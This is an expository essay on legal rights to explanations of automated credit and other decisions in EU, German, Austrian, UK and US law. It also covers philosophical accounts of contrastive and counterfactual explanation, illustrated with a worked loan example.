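The last point matters because the figure looks good to a layperson. TeamBank had a model made specially for a loan product that attracts riskier borrowers, and that model produces harsher predictions than SCHUFA's standard score for banks. The woman had no negative entries and had kept up with a mortgage. She could learn little from the number because she didn't know what the bank counted as low.

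To answer the second item, SCHUFA would have to go beyond the calculation and give part of what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, that is, a reason for using a feature at all. SCHUFA can presumably do this with statistics about past borrowers. Those would show that a feature predicts default, but not whether using it is fair.

The ranking requirement is harder to comply with than it looks because the ranking depends on the method. Either Ana's credit applications or her savings can come first, depending on whom the lender compares her with. Her income comes first if the lender counts the points each feature adds. An order to rank the factors must specify what they are ranked against, or the bureau can choose the basis.

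SCHUFA may keep secret its formulas, the exact coefficients and the make-up of its statistical comparison groups. But the court saw no legitimate reason to withhold the rest, particularly since SCHUFA had already announced its new score with twelve published criteria. According to IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse must take action against SCHUFA but may choose how. The judgment does not itself order SCHUFA to do anything, and the court allowed an appeal.

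### Proving that the score mattered

A person has a right to this explanation only if there was an automated decision, and someone who has only a bureau's score cannot easily show that. TeamBank argued that the score was one of many considerations, along with income and existing debts. The Wiesbaden court still found that the bank had relied on the score enough for there to be an automated decision. The bank had requested the score for every application, and a lender is unlikely to commission a special model and then give it little weight.

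Other courts have been stricter. OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), an order from the higher regional court in Nuremberg, states that the contract must depend decisively on the score. A mere possibility or abstract danger that the score influenced the other company is not enough.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, took the same view on 11 June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. It used such scores to decide whether customers could pay by instalments or on invoice, and a poor score could lead to an automatic refusal. Two years later the man asked the credit bureau for an explanation. A lower court ruled for him because the score was a decisive factor in how the company generally dealt with its customers. The bureau objected that it would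 then have to explain any score that might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to a decision.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed with the bureau and set the ruling aside. The lower court had not established what the company decided about this man or how the decision affected him. Without those facts, nobody could tell whether the score had significantly influenced a decision that mattered to him. This reasoning follows the wording of the GDPR fairly closely, but it creates a practical problem for applicants, because the evidence is held by a company that may have no interest in helping them.

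Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, dealt with that problem on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). Each claimant had received a letter in 2023 with a table of the scores SCHUFA had passed on in the previous year. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer 2026) describes one case in which the table listed probabilities from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent for inquiries by the same bank. The letter did not explain why they differed. The higher regional court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it weighted the data.

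SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to Dresden. Even so, the court's reasoning helps applicants in two ways. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. If SCHUFA transmits a score and a refusal follows shortly after, a court may presume that the score caused the refusal, so the applicant does not need the bank's internal files.

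If a score was decisive, SCHUFA also has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse simply by calling the method a business secret. The types are broad, such as credit activity in the previous year or the length of a person's credit history. Ana has one feature of each type, so an equivalent explanation would tell her that income gave her 80 points and savings 10, and that her applications took away 30. That would be a fairly full account of how the model produced her score. If each type included several facts, the same explanation would tell her which type had lowered her score but possibly not which fact.

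The presumption does not help people who have not been refused anything. The Bundesgerichtshof also doubted that the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. The court in Dresden must now examine each transmitted score separately, and the claimants must reword two requests that the judges found too vague.

Hubrig thinks this limit reduces a right of self-determination to a tool for limiting damage after the event. The criticism is stronger for people who want an explanation to help them plan than for those who want to contest a decision. Someone who has not been refused has nothing to contest, and the Court of Justice named contestation as the main purpose of the right. But a person who wants to repair a weak score before applying for a mortgage has to apply and be refused before they can ask for an explanation. Vredenburgh's argument for informed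 self-advocacy would give that person a claim to know the rules before applying.

### Newer rights to an explanation

Two newer European laws apply even when an employee makes the final decision. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 has applied since 20 November 2026 through the national laws that implement it. It covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages. The AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, contains a general right to an explanation in Article 86.

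| Law | Trigger | Who must explain | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which another company draws strongly | The organisation that takes the decision or produces the decisive score | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
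| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The organisation that uses the system | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The directive makes the biggest practical difference for loan applicants. It applies when an assessment "involves" automated processing, so the lender must still explain a decision that an employee has signed. It would therefore cover consumer lending at most of the banks in the European Central Bank's workshops, where staff took the credit decisions with a model's support. It also applies whether or not the loan is refused. The consumer can also express a view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

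It applies only to the lender. If the lender bought the score from a bureau, it may not know how the score was calculated, a problem the Court of Justice identified in 2023. The lender can say how much weight it gave the score, but it needs the bureau's cooperation to explain the score itself. Otherwise, the applicant has to make a second request under the GDPR. Courts have yet to say how much detail a "clear and comprehensible" explanation requires.

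In its law implementing the directive, Germany added section 37a to its data protection act to give scoring a secure legal basis after the 2023 ruling. The section also took effect on 20 November 2026. Bitkom (2026), an association of the German digital industry, argued that the February 2026 draft failed to provide that basis, and criticised in particular its absolute ban on using address data. An earlier government bill, which lapsed before parliament passed it, would have required scorers to tell people on request which data and criteria they had used and the relative weight of the most influential criteria. The Bundesgerichtshof later derived a similar requirement from the GDPR.

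Article 86 of the AI Act has a broader scope than the GDPR's right to an explanation but requires less explanation. It covers credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits, which are all on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III, although the list excludes credit assessments used to detect fraud. A job applicant whom a recruiter rejects on the basis of an AI system's ranking could therefore ask for an explanation, even though the GDPR's right might not apply because a person made the decision. The "main elements of the decision" that must be explained could be a short list of factors, and the article does not mention the model's logic.

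The third paragraph of Article 86, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, also limits the right to cases where EU law does not already provide it. For a consumer loan, the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive will often apply instead. Article 86 seems most useful for decisions about jobs, benefits and mortgages that a person makes with the help of a model. It may not cover the simplest models, since the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. If Ana's lender had set its weights by hand, she would probably have to rely on the other two laws.

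It is not clear whether she could use Article 86 yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for high-risk systems like these from August 2026 to December 2027, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Those duties are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amendment did not change Article 86, so formally the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also in Chapter III. An organisation could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk before the end of 2027. Even if that argument fails, the people using a system may struggle to explain its role until its maker has to give them adequate documentation.

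### A proposed change and the British version

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed to amend the GDPR, in a separate bill. The new Article 22 would clarify when organisations may automate a decision. They could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken the same decision. PPC Land noted that the proposal still needed legislative approval and could take years to have any effect. The Bundesgerichtshof's rulings are based on the existing text. If the amendment passed in that form, lenders could justify automatic refusals more easily, but the change would not remove their duty under Article 15 to explain them.

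The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a more permissive rule. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. If a significant decision is solely automated, meaning that no human was meaningfully involved, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

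The British Act does not define this information as an explanation of the result. British law also still includes the right to meaningful information about the logic involved, in the same words that the Court of Justice interpreted in CK's case. British courts may consider that judgment but do not have to follow it, so a lender in London could still argue, as Wachter and colleagues did in 2017, that a general description of its system is enough.

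## The American rule of principal reasons

In the United States, a person refused credit gets a much shorter explanation than European law requires, but gets it within weeks and without having to prove that a computer made the decision. The lender's duty to explain comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending that Congress amended in 1976 to require reasons. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal agency for consumer finance law, publishes an official commentary on that section.

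A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it takes "adverse action", it must give its reasons or tell the applicant about the right to receive them. Adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed its internal standards or fell short of the qualifying score, so telling Ana that she scored 60 and needed 100 would not be enough.

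The same duty applies when a loan officer decides without a model. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to come from the facts the officer actually reviewed. If a lender uses both a score and an officer, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both if the score fell into a grey band and the officer then refused the loan. An American applicant therefore avoids having to argue over how much a score mattered, a dispute that has occupied German and Austrian courts for years.

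### What the notice contains

Regulation B sets no maximum number of reasons. The customary limit of four comes from a remark in the commentary that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored. It must include every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see the connection with creditworthiness, as in the commentary's example of "age of automobile".

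The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Ana's lender could comply by sending a letter that listed "recent credit applications, savings, income" and gave no figures, weights or threshold. Ana could guess whether each was too high or too low, but someone who reads "age of automobile" may not know whether the car was too old or too new.

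Even a list this bare can help an applicant find a mistake. If the lender had recorded Ana's savings wrongly, a letter that cited her savings would surprise her and give her a reason to check.

Regulation B includes sample forms that lenders may copy. Form C-1 has a part headed "Principal Reason(s)" with a list of common reasons to tick (CustomsMobile's copy of the federal rules, checked for updates on 24 August 2026). The list includes insufficient income and the number of recent inquiries on a credit report, but not savings. Ana's lender would have to write savings in under "other", because ticking the nearest available box instead would break the rule.

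### Two ways to choose the reasons

A lender that uses a score has to decide which factors were the principal ones. The CFPB commentary describes two acceptable methods. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or those on which they fell furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum passing score.

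Suppose the applicants who narrowly passed at Ana's lender have, on average, an income of 43, savings of 7 and 2 credit applications. Their average score is 86 + 35 − 20 = 101.

| Feature | Ana's points | All applicants, average points | Ana's shortfall | Applicants who narrowly passed, average points | Ana's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 90 | 10 | 86 | 6 |
| Savings | 10 | 25 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
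| Credit applications | −30 | −10 | 20 | −20 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 105 | 45 | 101 | 41 |

Ana lost the most through her credit applications when compared with all applicants, but through her savings when compared with those who narrowly passed. The results differ because those who narrowly passed had applied for credit more often than the average applicant but had more savings. Both calculations use the same formula and are exact, and the lender may use either.

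If the lender lists all three features, the comparison group affects only their order, which the commentary does not prescribe. The choice of group matters more in a model with dozens of features. When only four fit in the letter, that choice can determine which ones the applicant hears about.

The result can also change even if the lender keeps the same method. The commentary lets lenders calculate the averages when developing the system or while using it. If the average savings of all applicants had risen from 5 to 7 since the lender built its model, Ana's shortfall on savings would be 25 points instead of 15. Savings would then come first in both comparisons.

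Which feature counts as the principal reason for Ana's refusal depends on whom the lender compared her with, and facts about Ana and the formula alone do not settle it. "Savings were the principal reason" is therefore incomplete unless the lender also names the comparison group, which theorists of explanation would call the foil. The lender knows which group it used, but Regulation B does not require it to tell her. It could easily do so by adding a few words to the letter, such as "compared with applicants who narrowly qualified".

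The rule still excludes many possible reasons. The lender could not cite Ana's address or job, because its formula ignores them, and income ranks last among her shortfalls on either comparison. But neither set of shortfalls shows which changes would have got her the loan. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan discuss further problems of this kind in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020).

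Both methods also require each factor to have its own points. That holds for Ana's formula and for any points table, but not for large collections of decision trees, in which the effect of one factor depends on the others. A lender with such a model first needs a post-hoc method to divide the score among the factors. The commentary accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison. That standard is unclear for a model on which nobody can make either comparison directly, and even in Ana's case the two approved methods rank different factors first.

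### Key factors in a credit score

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a decision rests at least partly on a consumer report, such as the file a credit bureau keeps on a person. It covers employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. If they used a credit score, they must disclose it along with up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. Unlike the commentary on Regulation B, the FCRA requires these factors to be listed in order of their effect on the score.

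The key factors behind a credit score can differ from the principal reasons for a lender's decision. A bureau might have given someone a low score mainly because of late payments, while the lender refused the loan mainly because of a low income that wasn't in the bureau's records. The lender has to disclose both the key factors and the principal reasons. Listing the key factors or telling the applicant that it consulted a credit report does not satisfy ECOA. An employer that rejects someone because of a report has no duty under ECOA to add its own reasons.

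### Federal guidance on complex models

Lenders began to use models that they could not easily explain, and the CFPB addressed the problem in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that a lender may not use a complex model if it cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions, and that failing to understand its own method is no defence. An endnote adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check that they are accurate, which the CFPB thought might be impossible for some models.

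The CFPB gave three purposes for the notice: to discourage discrimination by requiring lenders to explain their decisions, to show applicants how to improve their credit standing, and to let them correct decisions based on wrong information. A list of factors serves some of these purposes better than others. Ana can see from it which factors counted, but not how much more she needs to save or which figure the lender has on file.

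The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) is about how specific a lender's reasons must be. If a model refused someone because of their profession, the lender would probably break the law by citing "insufficient projected income", even if the model used the profession to predict income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods. The CFPB pointed to a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had reduced credit lines partly because customers used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

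The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 in a batch of 67 documents, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* records. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the agency withdrew the documents because of a general policy against issuing guidance, and in its notice it did not dispute the content or conclusions of any of them. The CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" in the notice, which America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes, but it would not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

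The law did not change. The circulars had never been binding, and the statute, Regulation B and the commentary remained in place. None of them makes an exception for complex models. NCLC (2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court. Lenders lost a clear warning from the regulator, above all on post-hoc explanations. The commentary requires reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored", but it gives no method for testing whether an approximation does so.

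### Changes and warnings in 2026

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective in July, but did not change the duty to give reasons. The amendment removed liability for *disparate impact*, which arises when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. This makes the notice less useful to some applicants. If an applicant learns that a lender counted an unusual feature, and suspects that it mostly hurts people of one ethnic group, they now have a weaker claim under federal credit law unless the lender intended to discriminate.

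PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records used in lending can serve as proxies for unfair practices. A notice that named "rental history" would be accurate but could still leave the applicant unaware of the proxy. The applicant's rights also depend on how the lender got the record. If it came in a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied it, but if the applicant provided it, there is no such company to identify.

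Consumer groups want stronger rules. In July 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked what standards of explainability Congress or regulators should set for AI in lending and housing. The National Fair Housing Alliance replied that consumers should have a right to an explanation of automated decisions and that testing should clarify how the systems reason (NFHA, 2026). In November, the advocacy group Better Markets objected that a new framework for supervising AI from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, ignores the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group had also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models.

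Much of that guarantee already exists in law, since ECOA requires lenders to give reasons whatever technology they use. The audits would add more, because an applicant who receives four plausible factors cannot tell whether they are the ones the model used, while an auditor with access to the model could test this.

### State rules beyond credit

No federal law gives job applicants, tenants or patients a general right to the reasons for an automated decision. California and Colorado have each passed rules that partly fill this gap, and in both states the main duties start on 1 January 2027.

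The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted its regulations on automated decision-making technology in 2025. They cover significant decisions by businesses about jobs, housing, education, healthcare and financial services, if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A person will be able to ask what the business used the technology for, how it processed their information to produce an output about them, and how the business used that output. This right resembles the European one more than the American credit notice, because the business explains a process instead of listing factors, and does so only on request. The right also does not apply if a person with the knowledge and authority to change the result actually reviews it. Businesses may withhold trade secrets.

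The regulations will change little for most borrowers, because the privacy law behind them exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. They also apply to businesses, not public agencies, so they do not help people who are denied public benefits. Separate California rules on automated hiring tools, in force since October 2025, prohibit discrimination and require employers to keep records for four years, but do not entitle applicants to an explanation.

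Colorado at first planned to extend the rule of principal reasons beyond lending. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required organisations to give principal reasons for adverse decisions about jobs, housing, insurance and other important matters. Organisations would also have had to disclose how much the AI system contributed to the decision, what types of data it processed and where the data came from. The legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it had applied.

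The replacement requires less. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the technology played. People can ask for more information, correct wrong data and, within limits, have a person reconsider the decision. An employer could accurately describe its software's role by writing that a program ranked all the candidates and the recruiter interviewed the top ten, without telling a rejected candidate what lowered their rank.

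### What each side of the Atlantic leaves out

The American credit notice leaves out everything that connects the factors to the result. Ana would not learn her points, the threshold or the effect of saving more, and the commentary expressly exempts the lender from explaining why it counts savings. In Vredenburgh's terms, she would get neither the rule nor the reasons for it. The court in Wiesbaden ordered SCHUFA to supply most of this information. Unlike the General Data Protection Regulation, ECOA also gives her no right to have a person reconsider the refusal. She can dispute errors in a credit report with the bureau, but that process does not cover a figure that the lender itself typed in wrongly.

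European law requires a fuller explanation, but the affected person usually has to request it, and under the General Data Protection Regulation must also show that an automated decision took place. Europe has no equivalent of the American commentary's instructions for choosing reasons, so a European bureau that must rank its factors has even more freedom than an American lender in how it does so.

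## Contrastive explanation: why this result rather than that one

When Ana asks why the lender refused her, she may want to know why it did not accept her, or why it accepted a colleague who earns the same. A *contrastive explanation* answers a question of the form "why this result rather than that one?" Philosophers call the alternative the *foil*, and people often leave it out when they ask why something happened. This would explain why the order of Ana's reasons changes with the comparison group, since her question is different for each group.

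### The implied "rather than"

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, divides every why-question into three parts. The topic is the fact the person asks about. The contrast class is a set of alternatives in which only the topic is true. The relevance relation determines what sort of reason the person wants. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear can be told that Eve offered him an apple, but someone who asks why he ate it rather than refusing it wants to know his motives.

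The kind of answer Ana needs depends on the relevance relation as well as the foil. "The other applicant had more savings" explains how the formula separated the two of them. But it does not answer her question if she wants to know why the lender counts savings at all, which is part of what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation.

Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, starts from the fact that every event has a huge number of causes. The causes of a car crash may include an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver, each with causes of its own. The explainer can use a foil, the alternative that didn't happen, to choose which causes to mention. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University invited him. He also went because he likes places with good friends and plenty of trains, but those would have been equally good reasons to visit Oxford.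 On his account, the answer leaves out anything that would also have helped cause the alternative.

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, objects that this test accepts causes that do not explain the contrast. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the invitation from Monash would not explain why he went there rather than to Oxford. It would still pass the test, because an invitation from Monash would not have caused a visit to Oxford. Comparisons between two people raise the same problem. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis could not have caused paresis in Jones, so it passes Lewis's test even if Jones also has syphilis.

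Lipton therefore requires an actual difference between the two cases. Under his *difference condition* (1990, quoted in Miller's 2021 *Contrastive explanation*), an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite something that helped cause P and has no "corresponding event" in the case where Q didn't happen. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones never had the disease. Lipton admits that "corresponding" is hard to define in general, but it is easy to define for a model with a fixed list of features, because every entry in Ana's record has a counterpart in every other applicant's.

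### Ben and Carla

Ana's lender accepted two other applicants, Ben and Carla, who both scored exactly 100.

| Feature | Ana | Ben | Carla | Points Ana loses against Ben | Points Ana loses against Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 40 | 55 | 0 | 30 |
| Savings | 2 | 10 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| Credit applications | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Score | 60 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

The lender refused Ana rather than Ben because of her savings. It refused her rather than Carla because of her lower income and her extra application. Both answers satisfy Lipton's condition, and they have no feature in common.

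An employee could give the answer about Ben without knowing the weights or the threshold. If the model uses only three features and Ana and Ben match on two of them, the third must have made the difference. Lipton compares this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which involves looking for a cause by comparing two cases that are alike in every relevant respect except one. The example also answers the objection that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", since fully explaining both Ana's refusal and Ben's acceptance would require the whole formula, which the employee doesn't need to explain the contrast.

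The employee could not explain the contrast with Carla in this way. Two features differ, and without the weights nobody can tell whether both mattered. One difference can also raise a score while another lowers it. An applicant with an income of 70, savings of 2 and 5 applications would also score 100. Compared with that person, Ana loses 60 points on income and gains 20 on applications. Lipton lists such cases among the problems the difference condition leaves open. For a points score, the lender can report both figures.

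### Miller's definition

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller reviewed more than 250 papers, covering what philosophers and psychologists had found about how people explain things. Miller later said that perhaps the most important finding was that explanations are contrastive, and turned it into a formal definition.

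The definition uses a causal model M, which consists of variables and equations for calculating some variables from others. The model and a set of starting values u together form a situation (M, u). In Ana's situation, the variables are her three features and the decision, and the formula and threshold form the equation for the decision.

Miller takes the definition of a cause from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of variables X with values x is an *actual cause* of an event if it meets three conditions. First, X = x and the event both occurred. Second, the event would not have occurred if X had taken some other values, with some further variables held at their actual values if necessary. Third, no smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions. A *partial cause* is any part of an actual cause.

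Let φ be the fact and ψ the foil. The pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ is a contrastive cause of ⟨φ, ψ⟩ in (M, u) if and only if:

1. X = x is a partial cause of φ in (M, u).
2. ψ is false in (M, u).
3. There is a non-empty set of variables W, with values w, such that X = y is a partial cause of ψ once W is set to w.
4. x and y differ for every variable in X.
5. No larger set of variables meets conditions 1 to 4.

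The explainer takes what helped to cause the actual result and pairs it with values that could have helped to cause the other result, leaving out only what the two have in common. To compare two real cases, Miller replaces the hypothetical situation in condition 3 with the second person's actual situation. For Ana and Ben, the pair is ⟨savings = 2, savings = 10⟩.

Whether a contrastive cause also counts as an explanation depends on what the recipient already knows. Let K be the set of starting values that the recipient considers possible. The pair is an explanation relative to K if:

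1. φ is true and ψ is false for every u in K.
2. The pair is a contrastive cause for every u in K in which X = x. Here Miller uses a looser notion of cause that allows superfluous parts.
3. No smaller set of variables meets condition 2.
4. The recipient is unsure beforehand about both halves of the pair.

The last condition fits Ana badly. She already knows that her savings are 2, but she doesn't know the formula, which the definition treats as given. The condition fits much better if the lender has recorded her savings wrongly, because she wouldn't know the figure in the file. To cover ordinary refusals, the definition would have to let the recipient be unsure about the model as well.

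The comparison with Carla raises a more technical problem. The strict notion of cause excludes Ana's applications. Without them she would still have scored only 90, so they did not cause the refusal by themselves. They would also be superfluous in any larger cause, because enough extra income or savings would have been enough for approval on its own. That leaves income, but with Carla's income of 55 Ana would still have scored only 90. The looser notion includes the applications, but it also includes irrelevant facts. If the lender's file recorded shoe sizes, which the formula ignores, the definition read literally would list any difference in shoe size between Ana and Carla.

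*Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) traces faults of this kind to the older definition of explanation on which Miller built. In one of its examples, lightning is enough to start a forest fire, while a dropped match starts one only if benzine has been spilled. When the recipient already knows about the lightning, the older definition never gives "lightning" alone as the explanation, only combinations such as "lightning and no match".

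Their two repaired versions keep the idea of a difference but change the definition it rests on. One new definition requires, roughly, that the cited facts be enough to bring about the event in every situation the recipient considers possible, and that none be superfluous. A lender could check its letters in a similar way. Ana would reach 90 with Carla's income alone, 70 with Carla's number of applications alone, and 100 with both, so the letter has to cite both facts and no others.

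### Two outcomes, two people or two dates

A contrast can be between two outcomes for one person, between two people, or between two dates. Miller borrows this division from the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, and adds comparisons between two versions of a model.

"Why did you refuse me rather than accept me?" concerns Ana alone, and its foil, her acceptance, never happened. Lipton explains that such questions are awkward because answering them means working out what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different, and there is usually more than one possibility. If Ana had got the loan, it might have been because she had more savings, a higher income or some of both.

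A comparison with Ben avoids this vagueness because his record exists. It cites a difference between two actual cases, whereas a counterfactual explanation cites a change to one case. With Ben, both explanations point to savings, since savings of 10 would also have got Ana the loan. They differ when the other person is far above the threshold. An applicant with an income of 70, savings of 14 and 1 application scores 200 and does better than Ana on every feature. All three differences are real, but Ana was only 40 points short and could have made them up with savings alone.

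Lipton thinks people who ask why one person's result differed from another's are often really asking about the first person, and use the second as a stand-in for what might have happened to the first. That is probably true of an applicant who wants to do better next time. It is less plausible for a woman who suspects that the lender favours men, because she wants to know how it treated the other applicant.

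A contrast between decisions made at different times can involve a change in the rules as well as in the person's record. If the lender had raised its threshold from 60 to 100 last year, Ana would have got the loan before the change with the same record, and the new threshold would fully explain the different result. The people who complained that their SCHUFA rating had dropped although their finances had not changed were asking for this kind of explanation. Miller's general definition allows for it because the pair can contain equations as well as values. The Court of Justice also required a comparison between two assessments of the same person when it said that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain why CK's two assessments differed.

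People may also ask why a result has stayed the same, as Ana would if she stopped applying for other credit and the lender refused her again. The answer is that she gained 30 points but needed 40.

### Whether people want contrasts

The user studies that Miller cites suggest that people ask for contrasts. Lim and Dey found in 2009 that "why not?" questions were important to users of applications that adapt to their surroundings. In the same year, Haynes and colleagues found that users of a virtual aviation pilot particularly wanted information about contrast cases. Wang and colleagues reported in 2019 that some clinicians using an AI system for diagnosis in intensive care wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

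These users were working with a system, and none of them had just been refused a loan or a benefit. The studies also cover what people ask for, not whether they understand the answer. Miller notes that most programs that answer "why not?" questions do not state the difference between fact and foil. He considers that step crucial for understanding and thinks it needs more research with users. When he wrote, he knew of no AI work on the question "why this result now, but that one last time?"

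### Who chooses the foil

In conversation, the person asking usually states or implies the foil. A refusal letter often arrives before Ana has asked anything, so the lender chooses the foil for her. American lenders may compare applicants with either of two group averages, and a lender that wants to avoid questions about one feature has a reason to pick the comparison that makes that feature look less important.

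The lender would keep this freedom even if it had to use the most similar accepted applicant. Ben differs from Ana in one feature, but so does an applicant with an income of 60, savings of 2 and 3 applications, who also scores 100. One comparison gives savings as the reason and the other gives income, and no fact about the model makes either reason the right one. A rule could require lenders to decide in advance how they will choose the foil and to name it in the letter. It could also let applicants ask for a second comparison of their own choice.

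If Ana chooses whom she is compared with, she may ask why the lender refused her but accepted a colleague. If the lender answers, she learns that her colleague got a loan and has more savings than she does, even if the lender leaves out the exact amounts. Her question presupposes that the colleague was accepted. If that is false, the lender could say so, which van Fraassen calls a correction, but this would tell Ana that her colleague had been refused.

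The Court of Justice ruled in CK's case that a European lender that wants to keep another customer's data from an applicant must submit the matter to an authority or court, which is a slow way to answer an ordinary question about a loan. A lender can protect other customers more easily by using a group average or an invented applicant with Ben's figures. An invented applicant illustrates the formula just as well as a real one, but it isn't evidence that the lender ever accepted anyone like that, so someone who suspects unequal treatment needs real cases.

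### Factors that both cases share

A contrastive explanation leaves out whatever the two cases have in common, including factors that did a great deal to produce the result. Hilton (1991) gives the example of the American decision to drop the bomb on Japan. The war between the two countries was a necessary condition of that decision. But they would also have been at war if the Americans had not dropped the bomb, so the war does not explain why they dropped it rather than not.

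A contrastive explanation can hide an unlawful factor. If Ana's lender secretly added 40 points for men, her score and Carla's would stay the same, and the lender could still truthfully say that it refused Ana rather than Carla because of income and applications. The explanation would not mention sex because both are women. A man with Ana's exact record would score 100 and get the loan, and sex would be the only difference between him and Ana.

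The weights and the threshold are also the same for every applicant, so comparing two of the lender's customers gives no grounds to question them. Ana would need to compare the lender's rule with an earlier version or with another lender's. To uncover the bonus for men, she would have to ask about a man whose record matched hers, and she has no way to find one. A regulator with access to the lender's files could search for pairs of men and women with matching records.

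## Counterfactual explanation and recourse: what would change the result

If a lender has no suitable accepted applicant to compare Ana with, it can describe an altered version of Ana instead. For example, it can tell her, "If your savings had been 10, you would have got the loan." This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which states a change in the features that would have changed the result. Ana can understand it without knowing the weights or the threshold.

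Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give people counterfactual explanations for every automated decision, favourable or not. Two of the three had recently argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation, and they presented counterfactuals as a way to explain decisions even where no law required it, without disclosing the model. They claimed that counterfactuals could help people understand why they got a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better one.

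A counterfactual explanation has a fixed form. The model returned a certain score because certain features had certain values, and it would have returned a different score if those values had been different and all other features had stayed the same. Assuming that everything else stays the same is harmless when describing a formula, but it causes a lot of trouble when the recipient takes the description as advice.

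### The search for the nearest passing record

To train a model, a computer holds the records of past borrowers fixed and adjusts the weights. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse. They hold the weights fixed and adjust one person's record until it passes, by solving this problem:

Minimise over x′ and maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

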